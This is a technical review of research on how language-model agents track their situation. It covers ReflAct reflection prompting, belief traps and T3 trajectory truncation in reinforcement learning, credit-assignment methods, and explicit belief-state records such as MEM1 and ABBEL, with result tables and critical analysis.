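Kim and colleagues replaced the thought at this point with a reflection that the agent was at cabinet 1, was holding nothing and had not yet found the soap bar. This time the agent went to cabinet 2 and eventually completed the task.

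The second case comes from ScienceWorld, where the agent had to boil lead. It saw a paper cup of lead on a table in the workshop. Its next thought included the words "Now that I have lead", and it teleported to the foundry to use the blast furnace, leaving the cup on the table. When its reasoning included a reflection that it had found the cup, the agent picked it up first.

Both cases involve mistaken beliefs about the state, though the transcript contained the correct information. Kim and colleagues also blame short-sighted planning, and their clearest example comes from Jericho, a set of classic text adventure games. The agent had to find a room under a rock on an island, and its instructions included a reminder to bring a tool for breathing underwater. The ReAct agent found a shovel, took it because it needed a tool, and started digging, while the ReflAct agent found a snorkel. The ReAct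 agent was right about what it was holding, but a shovel doesn't help with breathing underwater.

These are hand-picked cases. They show that such errors occur and that changing the thought can correct them, but not how often either happens.

### The instruction to reflect

Kim and colleagues define the best thought as the one that leads the model to the actions with the highest expected return:

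τ* = argmax_τ Σₐ π(a | c ⊕ τ) E[G | s, a]

Here c ⊕ τ is the context with the thought τ added, and G is the discounted sum of future rewards. The formula uses the true state s, which the agent cannot see, so a lucky guess about which cabinet holds the soap would score higher than a sound plan for searching all the cabinets. If the action value Q(b, a) replaced the last term, the thought's score would depend on the information the agent had.

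The formula motivates a change to the prompt, but ReflAct doesn't calculate either quantity. The ReAct prompt in these experiments tells the model to "think about the current condition and plan for your future actions". ReflAct instead tells it to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". Each step still takes a single call to the model.

In the prompt's worked examples, after the agent finds a spray bottle in a cabinet, the ReAct version reads "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it." The ReflAct version gives the agent's location, mentions the bottle, and adds that finding it "brings me closer to completing the task of placing it on the toilet". It does not state the next action, so the model has to infer it.

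A reflection can also help an agent recover from an error. In another ALFWorld run, the agent tried to cool a lettuce with the fridge while standing at a countertop, and was told only that nothing happened. It wrote that it had to be at the fridge, went there and cooled the lettuce. The soap-bar agent received the same reply but repeated its mistake.

Kim and colleagues describe the reflection as encoding the agent's belief state, but unlike the probability distribution a POMDP uses, it usually gives one account of the situation without indicating how likely that account is to be wrong. This works well enough for facts the agent has observed, such as what it is holding, but the agent cannot use it to judge whether one growl is enough evidence to open a door. Models trained to write out their beliefs are meant to address this kind of problem.

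### Results by model and benchmark

The main experiments tested four models on 134 ALFWorld tasks, 211 ScienceWorld tasks and 20 Jericho games. Each cell below gives the success rates without thoughts, with ReAct and with ReflAct, in that order.

| Model | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | Jericho (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 / 85.1 / 93.3 | 50.2 / 55.9 / 57.8 | 10 / 20 / 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 / 53.0 / 66.4 | 21.8 / 37.0 / 37.0 | 5 / 15 / 20 |
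| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 / 81.3 / 83.6 | 46.4 / 53.1 / 58.8 | 5 / 10 / 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 / 29.1 / 60.5 | 14.2 / 27.5 / 33.2 | 0 / 0 / 10 |

In ScienceWorld, "success" here means earning at least 0.7 of the available reward, so a successful agent may not have finished the experiment. Kim and colleagues set this threshold after finding that the environment sometimes reported success when the agent had made little progress. For Jericho, they required the full reward because the game could report success even after the player had died.

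ReflAct did at least as well as ReAct in every comparison, but its headline gains are relative, which makes the improvement sound larger than it is. The reported 36.4% gain over ReAct on ALFWorld is the mean of four relative gains: 2.8% for Llama-3.1-70B, 9.6% for GPT-4o, 25.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 108% for Llama-3.1-8B. The average gain is 13.8 percentage points, or 8.0 without Llama-3.1-8B. The overall gain of 27.7% averages the ALFWorld result with relative gains of 8.5% on ScienceWorld and 38.1% on Jericho, both of which measure average reward instead of success.

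Some of these gains reflect a small number of tasks. GPT-4o's rise from 85.1% to 93.3% is 11 tasks out of 134. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 16 percentage points for the difference. Llama-3.1-70B's gain is three tasks. On Jericho, each game counts for five percentage points, so GPT-4o's improvement from 20% to 35% is three games, and GPT-4o-mini's is one. Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 42 tasks on ALFWorld is too large to attribute to chance in a single comparison.

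Two further tests gave similar results. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, scored 60.5% without thoughts, 65.7% with ReAct and 80.6% with ReflAct. On BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent moves between rooms and handles objects, ReflAct made more progress than ReAct with all four models tested. The gains ranged from 4 to 12 points over 50 episodes.

### Stating the situation and relating it to the goal

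To test whether any reminder of the situation would help as much, Kim and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write different things before each ALFWorld action.

| What the model writes first | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| A ReAct thought | 29.1% |
| The current state | 28.4% |
| The goal | 20.9% |
| The state and the goal | 29.9% |
| The state, the goal and a thought about what to do next | 39.6% |
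| A reflection on the state in relation to the goal | 60.5% |

Describing only the state and the goal did no better than ReAct. Adding a thought about the next action helped on ALFWorld, but that version still scored below ReAct on ScienceWorld and Jericho. ReflAct's extra benefit seems to come from saying how the state relates to the goal: what the agent has achieved, what is missing, and what is in the way.

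The distinction is less clear in practice than in the instructions, because some of the example reflections mention the next step, such as returning to the dining table or opening a closed fridge. The other versions also had to follow a stricter format, with labelled fields for the state or the goal. The experiment used the model on which ReflAct had by far its largest advantage, so the 21-point gap between the last two rows may not carry over to stronger models.

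Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with the World Knowledge Model (WKM), a separately trained model that gives an agent general guidance for the task and a description of its current state. Adding WKM to ReAct improved the results of Llama-3.1-8B, though not to the level of ReflAct. Replacing the agent's thoughts with WKM's state descriptions worsened its performance. A description from a separate model can be wrong, and even a correct one leaves out what the state means for the goal.

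They also let agents retry failed tasks using Reflexion's written comments. After several attempts, agents using Reflexion with ReAct or with no thoughts still did worse than ReflAct on its first attempt. Adding Reflexion to ReflAct raised GPT-4o's success rate on ALFWorld from 93.3% to 94.8%, a gain of two tasks. Reflexion can only help after an agent has failed, whereas reflecting during the run may prevent the failure. This difference matters more than the scores show when an agent cannot retry, for example because it has already bought the wrong item.

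### Which failures remain

On ALFWorld, ReflAct was never the only agent to fail a task, with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Kim and colleagues conclude that reflection does not introduce new kinds of failure, but the evidence is fairly weak because few such tasks would be expected anyway. ReflAct with GPT-4o failed nine tasks. If the three agents' failures were unrelated, both other agents would be expected to complete about six of those nine. The equivalent number for Llama-3.1-8B is about three. The expected numbers are lower still because some tasks are hard for every agent.

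The appendix to the ReflAct paper defines hallucinated actions as those that produce an error such as "Nothing happens". Averaged over the four main models, ReflAct had a lower rate of hallucinated actions than ReAct, although it wrote slightly more text per step. It also needed fewer steps on ALFWorld, with an average of 16.5 compared with 18.6 for ReAct. Longer reasoning therefore does not in itself make an agent lose track of its situation.

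However, an error message is an imperfect sign of a mistaken belief. If the soap-bar agent had walked to another cabinet and then returned to cabinet 1, the environment would have accepted both moves, though the return would have been just as pointless. An agent may also receive an error for wording a sensible command badly.

Some of ReflAct's remaining failures have other causes. GPT-4o did worst on heating tasks, completing 78.3%. It failed some because it ran out of time before finding the object, and another because it used a mug when the task was to put a hot cup in a cabinet. Keeping accurate track of the agent's location and inventory also does not correct a mistaken belief about the rules. Llama-3.1-8B completed only 38.7% of the cleaning tasks, mainly because it looked for soap or other cleaning tools when the simulator needed only the "clean" command at a sink.

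### What the worked examples contribute

ReflAct changes both the prompt's instruction and its worked example of a completed task. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the thoughts in the example as reflections. Research on ReAct suggests that such examples can have a large effect.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* and its later journal version examined what makes ReAct work by changing one part of the examples at a time. In the journal version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, reported these success rates on ALFWorld:

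| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the beginning | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| One example from a different type of task | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
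| Both examples from a different type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

The placebo thoughts contained no information about the task, only advice such as taking a deep breath and working step by step. They did about as well as real thoughts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and somewhat better for GPT-4. When both examples came from a different type of task, every model failed almost completely, although all the tasks use much the same commands. GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when its examples showed how to put away one object but the task was to put away two.

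Bhambri and colleagues keep the earlier version's conclusion about the similarity between examples and task, and the last row strongly supports it. They also conclude that the content of the thoughts matters little. This fits the GPT models better than Claude 3 Opus, which lost 26.6 points with placebo thoughts. The GPT-4 and Claude figures come from only 60 tasks each.

Bhambri and colleagues' finding that thoughts matter little is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that they strongly influence the next action. The placebo examples still showed a complete sequence of correct actions, which a model could imitate without any useful thoughts. A thought may also change the next action a great deal without improving it on average. In the microwave experiment, Kim and colleagues inserted a thought at one point in a run, while Bhambri and colleagues changed the whole pattern that the model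 had to follow.

ReflAct and ReAct use versions of the same example on ALFWorld, so the similarity between example and task cannot by itself explain why ReflAct does better. *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026), which follows ReflAct's prompts for its own comparison, also gives each agent one example matched to the type of task. But the model may report its state because it is copying ReflAct's rewritten example, regardless of the instruction. If so, ReflAct might lose much of its advantage when no close example is available.

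The ALFWorld examples also differ in how often they include reasoning. In the example about putting a spray bottle on a toilet, the ReAct version has three thoughts for six actions, and the ReflAct version has six reflections. An agent that imitates them will check its situation twice as often with ReflAct. In the ScienceWorld example, both versions have a thought or reflection before every action, and there GPT-4o gained only 1.9 points with ReflAct and GPT-4o-mini gained nothing. More frequent reasoning may therefore account for some of the ALFWorld gain. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the two versions of the Jericho examples also include reasoning equally often, and ReflAct raised the average reward there for all four models.

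Kim and colleagues tested other wordings. Three paraphrases of the instruction kept GPT-4o-mini within 2.3 points of its original 66.4%, and rewording the example changed the four main models' scores by at most 2.3 points. ReflAct is thus not sensitive to exact phrasing. But every version combined a reflective instruction with a reflective example, so these tests cannot separate their effects. Pairing the ReflAct instruction with the ReAct example, and the ReAct instruction with the ReflAct example, would separate them.

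### Later tests of ReflAct

In *SGG-ReflAct*, Jung and Jung (2026) rebuilt both agents in a single codebase and tested them on three of the same models. Each cell gives the success rate with ReAct, then with ReflAct.

| Model | ALFWorld, original | ALFWorld, rerun | ScienceWorld, original | ScienceWorld, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% / 93.3% | 80.6% / 89.6% | 55.9% / 57.8% | 59.2% / 55.5% |
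| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0% / 66.4% | 45.5% / 62.7% | 37.0% / 37.0% | 40.8% / 40.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% / 60.5% | 29.9% / 35.8% | 27.5% / 33.2% | 18.5% / 25.6% |

Jung and Jung, who tested ReflAct as a baseline for their own method, largely replicated the ALFWorld gains for the two GPT models. But the largest gain in the original study, for Llama-3.1-8B, shrank from 31.4 points to 5.9, although ReAct scored almost the same in both studies. Jung and Jung had less reason than ReflAct's inventors to tune it, which may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the small model's large gain depends on details of the set-up. On ScienceWorld, GPT-4o did slightly worse with ReflAct than with ReAct.

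In the rerun's ScienceWorld tests, 34.2% of GPT-4o's commands were invalid with ReflAct, compared with 20.9% when the same model wrote no thoughts. Yet the agent without thoughts completed slightly fewer tasks, so a low error rate is not enough to show that an agent understands its situation. With Llama-3.1-8B and ReflAct, the share of invalid commands rose from 14.5% in the first third of a run to 71.4% in the last third, so regular reflection did not keep this model on track.

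Jung and Jung suggest that the final goal is often too distant to guide the next step. Their agent first plans four subgoals, then reflects on its state relative to the current one. This raised Llama-3.1-8B to 50.7% on ALFWorld and 33.6% on ScienceWorld. On ScienceWorld, adding only the plan to the prompt raised the score by 1.9 points, and directing each reflection at the current subgoal raised it by another 6.1. This supports the earlier finding that information in the prompt helps more when the model has to relate its situation to that information. The benefit was greatest in tasks with a strict order of steps. On boiling tasks, which Kim and colleagues had used to illustrate ReflAct's advantage, ReflAct with Llama-3.1-8B completed none, while the subgoal version completed 55.6%.

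*MetaAct* (2026) compared the two agents on 60 ScienceWorld tasks, keeping the worked examples and other settings fixed. Each agent completed three tasks, but ReflAct raised the partial-credit score from 27.5 to 31.9 out of 100 and used 27% fewer steps. This suggests that reflection can help an agent make progress and still not prevent an irreversible mistake, here choosing the wrong object with the "focus" command. With so few successes, the test was unlikely to detect a moderate difference in success rate.

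The newest model named in these comparisons is Qwen3-8B, from 2025. Kim and colleagues switched off its extended reasoning because the long traces often kept it from producing a usable thought and action. It is still unknown how much ReflAct would help the leading models of 2026. A model that already reviews its situation at length before acting may gain little from an instruction to review it in one sentence.

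## How mistaken beliefs grow, and how training can reinforce them

One wrong belief can spoil many later steps, as it did for the agent that kept returning to a cabinet it had already searched. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, using tasks where an agent has to ask questions to get the information it lacks. They call the drift of an agent's belief away from the true state belief deviation. They argue that errors compound during a run, and that the wasted steps at the end can then cause training to discourage good early questions.

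### Distance from the truth

Zou and colleagues measure how far a belief b is from the truth with

Ψ(b) = −log b(s*)

where b(s*) is the probability that the agent gives to the true state s*. Ψ is zero when the agent is certain of the truth, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Only someone who knows the answer can calculate it.

One of their tasks is a number-guessing game. Suppose the hidden number has four different digits, all between 1 and 5. The agent guesses 1234 and learns that three digits are in the right place and none is misplaced. Four numbers fit: 5234, 1534, 1254 and 1235. Say the answer is 1254.

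| Guess | Belief in 1254 afterwards | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 1243, followed by a correct update | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1235, followed by a bad update | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The second guess has two correct digits in the right place and one in the wrong place, which rules out 5234 and 1534. The third guess is wrong, so only 1254 is left, and a correct update would reduce Ψ to zero. Instead, the agent misreads the feedback and starts to favour 1534, which it had already ruled out. It is now further from the truth than after the first guess, even though its transcript contains enough information to identify the answer.

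### The belief-trap region

An agent's expected progress on a step is the information it can expect from the answer minus its update error. The expected information is how much closer to the truth a perfect Bayesian reasoner would get on average, starting from the same belief. This average is never negative, although a single misleading growl in the tiger problem can move even a perfect reasoner further from the truth. The update error, c(b), is how much further from the truth the agent ends up, on average, than that reasoner would.

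Zou and colleagues then assume that update errors grow with distance from the truth. Once Ψ(b) is above some threshold,

c(b) ≥ mΨ(b) − c₀

where m is a positive constant and c₀ is zero or more. Their first theorem follows because one answer can carry only so much information, while the error keeps growing. In the tiger problem, a growl brings a perfect reasoner at most about 1.21 closer to the truth on average, however wrong it was before. If m were 0.5 and c₀ were zero, the error would outweigh this once Ψ passed 2.43, when the agent's belief in the tiger's true position is below about 9%. Beyond some such point expected progress is zero or negative, and Zou and colleagues call these beliefs the belief-trap region.

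They describe the region as absorbing, which normally means nothing leaves it. Their proof shows only that an agent's distance from the truth does not shrink on average, so a lucky update could still get it out. The proof also requires every answer to have some minimum probability in every state. The number game does not meet this condition because its feedback is exact, and one answer can take a perfect reasoner from near-certainty about the wrong number to certainty about the right one. A second part of the theorem limits how long an agent can take to reach the trap, but only if a perfect reasoner would also stay far from the truth until then. It does not show that most agents reach the trap.

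The theorem therefore depends heavily on its assumption about errors. Zou and colleagues tested the assumption on a task in which an agent estimates how much a user cares about different features of a film. For more than 150,000 updates by Qwen2.5 models, they compared the new estimate with the result of a standard statistical update. The error did tend to grow with distance from the true preferences, with a fitted slope of about 0.10 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.47 for the 32-billion one. However, they measured squared distance instead of Ψ, and chose the threshold for each fit by looking at where large errors appeared. The larger model's steeper slope also seems to conflict with their suggestion that weaker models have a larger m and so fall into traps sooner.

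*From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025) also found that models stall. On AR-Bench, the set of question-asking tasks it introduced, models made progress early and then quickly levelled off. A belief trap would produce this pattern, but so would running out of good questions to ask.

### Credit assignment

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Here, the score comes only at the end of a run. If an agent asks ten questions and then gives a wrong answer, the algorithm has only one score for evaluating all ten questions. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

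Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, handles this with a critic, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from any point in a run. If Vₜ is the prediction before step t and rₜ is any reward at that step, the immediate effect of the step is

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

A step that improves the agent's prospects has a positive δ. The credit for a step, known as its advantage, also includes the effects of later steps:

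Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later effects count. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose that in the number game the critic's prediction always equals the agent's belief in the right answer. Guessing 1243 raises the prediction from 0.25 to 0.5, a change of +0.25. The bad update after the next guess lowers it to 0.1, a change of −0.4. If λ is 0, the guess 1243 gets a credit of +0.25. If γ and λ are both 1, as in Zou and colleagues' experiments, it gets 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15 on average, so training discourages the guess even though it halved the possibilities. If the agent had updated correctly and answered 1254, the credit for the same guess would have been +0.75.

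### Whether a useless tail can reverse early credit

A second theorem is meant to show when this reversal happens. Take a question asked Δ steps before the agent enters the trap, in a run that then continues for L more steps. Let ρ be the minimum amount by which belief in the truth falls, on average, at each step inside the trap. Let κ be the minimum rate at which the critic's prediction rises with that belief. When γλ is close to 1, the theorem guarantees that the question gets negative credit on average if

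κρ > Δ ÷ L

The condition cannot be met, so this does not show that a long enough tail will always reverse the credit. Belief in the truth lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall by at most 1 over the whole tail, which means ρL ≤ 1. The formal proof assumes that the critic's predictions also lie between 0 and 1, so κ ≤ 1. Together these give κρL ≤ 1, but the condition requires κρL > Δ, and Δ is at least 1. A longer tail doesn't help, because the average fall per step then has to be smaller. Lower values of γλ don't help either.

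The proof allows every step before the trap to raise the prediction by as much as 1, and the later steps can never outweigh that much early credit. In the number game, the early gain was only 0.25, so a later fall of 0.4 was enough to make the credit negative. The credit can therefore turn negative, but the theorem does not establish any case in which it must.

Zou and colleagues also directly measured the credit given to early tokens. In failed runs from agents trained with PPO, they averaged the advantage over the first 500 tokens. The averages were negative, and they were lower when the runs could go on for more turns and higher when the researchers cut off the ends of the runs.

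The negative sign is weak evidence for the theory, because failed runs would produce it without any trap. When γ and λ are both 1, the predictions in the middle of a run cancel out, and the credit for a step is the final reward minus Vₜ. A failed run has a final reward of 0, so the credit is −Vₜ, whatever happened in between. Successful runs would offset these negative values, but the average excludes them. Zou and colleagues' curves for one task also go below −1, which is impossible for −Vₜ if Vₜ is at most 1. The training software may have rescaled the numbers, or the critic's predictions may have been too high. The differences between long and short tails are more informative, but they do not show that good questions get negative credit when all runs are counted.

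A well-trained critic should also make reversal less common. If an agent usually fails to use the answers to its good questions, the critic will learn to predict this, and its prediction will not rise much when the agent asks one. The question then gets little credit, positive or negative. That credit is accurate for the current agent, but it does not reinforce good questions while the agent learns to use the answers.

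Later work by the same group supports this weaker effect. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the agent's questions and the answers the same but changed how the beliefs were updated. Informative questions were much more closely related to reward when a stronger model or a hand-written rule updated the beliefs than when the agent did.

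They also found that training can make an agent less responsive to evidence. In MediQ, a task in which an agent questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer to a medical question, they replaced all the patient's replies with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's score from 41.3% to 30.5% before training, but only from 61.0% to 55.5% after training. The trained agent did better overall, but it relied less on the patient's replies and stuck more closely to its initial judgement. One would expect this if training rewards good first guesses more reliably than good questions.

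### Cutting runs that have stalled

Zou and colleagues address belief traps with T3 ("Truncating Belief-Trapped Trajectories"). During training, a program tracks which hypotheses are still possible and ends a run when their number has not shrunk for a fixed number of steps. Training then uses only the part of the run before the cut. After training, the agent runs without T3.

They tested it on five tasks. Number guessing and situation puzzles come from AR-Bench, and the other three build on *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a Google benchmark that scores conversations with fixed rules. The rule for cutting a run differs by task because progress looks different in each.

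| Task | What the agent has to do | When T3 cuts the run |
|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | Find a hidden number of three or four digits | The agent guesses a number that earlier feedback has ruled out |
| Situation puzzles | Explain a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | Five answers in a row are "Unknown" |
| Circuit decoding | Work out which circuits in a list are the hidden ones by testing inputs | Three tests in a row rule out nothing |
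| Preference estimation | Infer how much a user values each feature of a film | The estimate moves away from the true preferences twice in a row |
| Film recommendation | Use the inferred preferences to choose from a list of new films | The same as for preference estimation |

The number-guessing rule treats every impossible guess as a sign that the agent has lost track, so it can end a run at a useful step. In the earlier example, 1243 could not be the answer after the first guess, because every remaining candidate contained a 5. Guessing it still halved the possibilities. T3 would have ended the run there, although the general principle would have let it continue.

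The rules for preference estimation and film recommendation require the user's true preferences. The program already has these in training, where it uses them to score the run, but T3 is harder to apply where nobody knows the answer. The situation puzzles also depend on a known answer, since the judge that answers "Unknown" is another language model with access to the solution.

Zou and colleagues tried versions that avoid this. For situation puzzles, cutting a run short when a question closely resembled an earlier one worked as well as the original rule. For preference estimation, they cut runs short when the agent's own estimate had almost stopped changing. At three thresholds, this scored 44.3%, 50.7% and 49.0%, compared with 49.0% for the rule that uses the true preferences and 42.0% for ordinary training. A version that adjusted its threshold during training reached 60.3% at one setting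 but only 39.7% to 44.3% at the other four, so the best result may not be reliable.

### Results of cutting

The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with PPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and group sequence policy optimization (GSPO). GRPO and GSPO have no critic. They compare several attempts at the same task and give every token in an attempt the same credit. If one of five attempts succeeds, each of its tokens gets a credit of about +2, and each token in the four failures gets about −0.5. A good question in a failed run therefore gets the same negative credit as the useless steps that followed it. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) points out that such methods do not identify which step changed the outcome.

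The second theorem concerns a critic's predictions, so it does not apply to GRPO or GSPO, which have no critic. Yet the largest gains from T3 came with these two algorithms. Each cell below gives the score without T3, then with it.

| Task | Before training | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 20.9 | 91.6 / 94.0 | 61.3 / 91.4 | 96.1 / 99.7 |
| Situation puzzles | 19.5 | 28.8 / 36.9 | 36.5 / 39.5 | 36.6 / 37.0 |
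| Circuit decoding | 12.5 | 61.7 / 77.8 | 79.3 / 81.3 | 77.7 / 81.0 |
| Preference estimation | 23.7 | 42.0 / 49.0 | 51.7 / 52.3 | 59.0 / 62.0 |
| Film recommendation | 27.7 | 24.3 / 38.0 | 12.0 / 32.7 | 14.7 / 55.7 |

The situation-puzzle scores measure how many words the agent's explanation shares with the correct one. The other scores are percentages of tasks solved. A preference-estimation task counts as solved if the agent's estimate is close enough to the truth.

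T3 raised every score in the table, but by very different amounts. With GRPO, the gain on preference estimation was two tasks out of 300. On a second measure for situation puzzles, which compares characters instead of words, GSPO scored 0.1 points lower with T3. The results don't show how much scores varied across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

T3's two most striking gains were over weak baselines. In number guessing, T3 raised GRPO from 61.3% to 91.4%, about what PPO achieved without T3. In film recommendation, training without T3 made the model worse than it was before training, whichever algorithm was used. GSPO with T3 reached 55.7%, a gain of 41 points over GSPO alone and 28 over the untrained model. Zou and colleagues report that training without T3 was often unstable, with rewards rising and then collapsing, so some of T3's largest gains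 may come from preventing a collapse. Even the best film score was well below the 83% that OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from early 2025, achieved without training on the task.

To test whether it matters where runs are cut, Zou and colleagues also cut them at random. In circuit decoding with PPO, a 10% chance of stopping at each step raised the score from 61.7% to 69.0%, close to the 69.2% from a strict version of T3 that cut runs after two unhelpful tests. The score fell to 57.5% with a 20% chance and to 13.2% with a 50% chance, almost the same as with no training. At 50%, only about one run in a thousand would get through ten steps, so the agent could rarely gather enough evidence to answer. For preference estimation, random cutting gave scores between 39.0% and 44.7%.

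Shorter runs alone can therefore account for some of the benefit. The rest seems to depend on cutting at the right time, since cutting after three or four unhelpful circuit tests gave 77.8% and 79.3%, well above any random cut. Waiting too long removed the benefit in other tasks. In preference estimation, cutting only after seven bad updates in a row gave 42.0%, the same as ordinary training.

These results do not establish that T3 works by protecting the credit of early questions. For PPO, that explanation holds only if the shortened run keeps the critic's prediction at the cut as its final value. If the run stops when the agent's belief is 0.5, the guess 1243 then gets credit of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. If the program treats the cut as a failure worth nothing, the guess gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, the same as in any other failed run. Cutting could still help by penalizing stalling. In number guessing,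 for example, an agent would learn that it cannot win after making a guess that earlier feedback has ruled out.

T3 helped some other models less. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B gained little, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained 18.5 points on circuit decoding. T3 still helped that larger model on puzzles harder than those it had trained on, though the gain was only 4.2 points with 30 candidate circuits instead of 10. All these models are small by 2026 standards, and the experiments do not show how often larger models fall into belief traps or whether T3 would help them.

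### Giving credit to single questions and beliefs

Cutting a run removes the useless steps at the end but does not identify which earlier steps were useful. The paper on information self-locking proposes AREW, a method that adjusts the credit for each step within a run. It marks a question as useful if the reply contained new evidence and useless otherwise. It also marks each belief update by whether the agent's confidence in the correct answer rose, which again requires knowing the correct answer during training. AREW then moves credit from the useless steps to the useful ones without changing the final reward.

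AREW improved on ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. On MediQ, it raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 50.5% to 61.3%. On a version of preference estimation that asks about three features at a time, the score rose from 18.3% to 80.3%. Randomly reversing 10% of the marks on that second task lowered the score to 40.0%, but with 20% reversed it was 65.0%. With half reversed, the marks carry no information, yet the score was still 30.3%. This uneven pattern suggests that results can vary a great deal between training runs, so a single large gain is weak evidence of how much a method helps.

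In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for the accuracy of its beliefs. The agent, ReBel, states what it believes before each action, and a program checks those statements against the next observation. If the agent says a key is in a box and then finds the box empty, it loses reward at that step, not only at the end of the run. The check needs no human labels, but it covers only what the next observations reveal. An agent could also earn this reward by taking steps whose results it can already predict, so the task reward must still encourage exploration.

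With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ReBel succeeded on 93.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. But the best of the outcome-trained agents described earlier did about as well with a model of the same size and no reward for beliefs. At least on ALFWorld, better credit assignment for actions seems to be enough to overcome much of the problem.

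## Writing down what is known and how surely

An agent that works from its transcript has to reconstruct its situation at every step, and the transcript keeps growing. Several groups have tried replacing the transcript with an explicit belief state, a short record that the agent updates after each observation. A correct belief state holds everything about the past that matters to the next choice, so in principle the agent loses nothing it needs. But a language model usually writes the record, and the agent cannot recover what the model leaves out.

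### One search, three records

Suppose an agent has to fetch some milk and has found none on the countertop. It is standing next to a closed cupboard, and the fridge is at the other end of the house. The milk is in the fridge with probability 0.7 and in the cupboard with probability 0.3.

| Form of record | What the agent reads before its next step |
|---|---|
| Full log | Every command and reply so far, including the list of things on the countertop |
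| Prose summary | There is no milk on the countertop. The milk is in the fridge. |
| Claims with labels | It is confirmed that there is no milk on the countertop. The milk is probably in the fridge. It is possible that the milk is in the cupboard. |

The log keeps all the evidence, but the model has to work out where the milk might be each time it reads the log. The summary is shorter, but it replaces "probably in the fridge" with "in the fridge", and this changes which step looks best.

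Suppose the milk is in the cupboard with probability 0.3 and in the fridge with probability 0.7. Looking in the cupboard takes one step, and walking to the fridge and opening it takes six. An agent that tries the cupboard first needs 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.2 steps on average. An agent that goes straight to the fridge needs 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 13 = 8.1, because it sometimes has to walk back. If the milk were certainly in the fridge, going straight there would take six steps and trying the cupboard first would take seven. A summary that lists the milk as in the fridge, without the probability, therefore leads the agent to the worse route. It also gives the agent no second place to look if the fridge has no milk.

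### Beliefs written as prose

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) train a model to rewrite a single "internal state" at every step. This text combines the agent's memory with its reasoning about what to do next, and a program deletes the older material. The model is rewarded only for the task itself, so it has to learn what to keep. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of questions that it had to research, then tested it on lists of 16 questions. It scored 3.5 times as high as a model twice its size without this training, and its peak memory use was 3.7 times smaller.

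*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) uses one model call to update the belief and a second to choose an action from that belief alone, so the belief can be checked for mistakes. The paper tests this method without training on five tasks, including Wordle, Mastermind and a customer-service problem. Compared with reading the full history, performance fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2024 or 2025. Some beliefs contained bad deductions, such as that a secret code could not repeat a character. Others included events that had never happened. A model with the full history could catch such errors by rereading it, but a model with only the belief carried them forward until a new observation contradicted them.

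Training with a method called belief grading reduced the problem. The model writes several versions of the same update, and a program rewards the better ones. In a game of guessing a three-character code, the grader checked whether the belief listed exactly the characters still possible at each position. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 9.0 wrong guesses, compared with 10.8 without grading and 9.7 for a model trained with the full history. On a collaborative programming task, Lidayan and colleagues used a more general grader, which measured how well the belief helped the model reconstruct the latest observation. The share of software tests passed rose from 45.5% to 47.9%, below the 51.9% with full history.

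On the 16-question lists, ABBEL with a penalty for overlong beliefs scored 40% higher than MEM1 and used a third less memory. Keeping reasoning out of the record appears to help, since MEM1's states were much longer and full of old reasoning.

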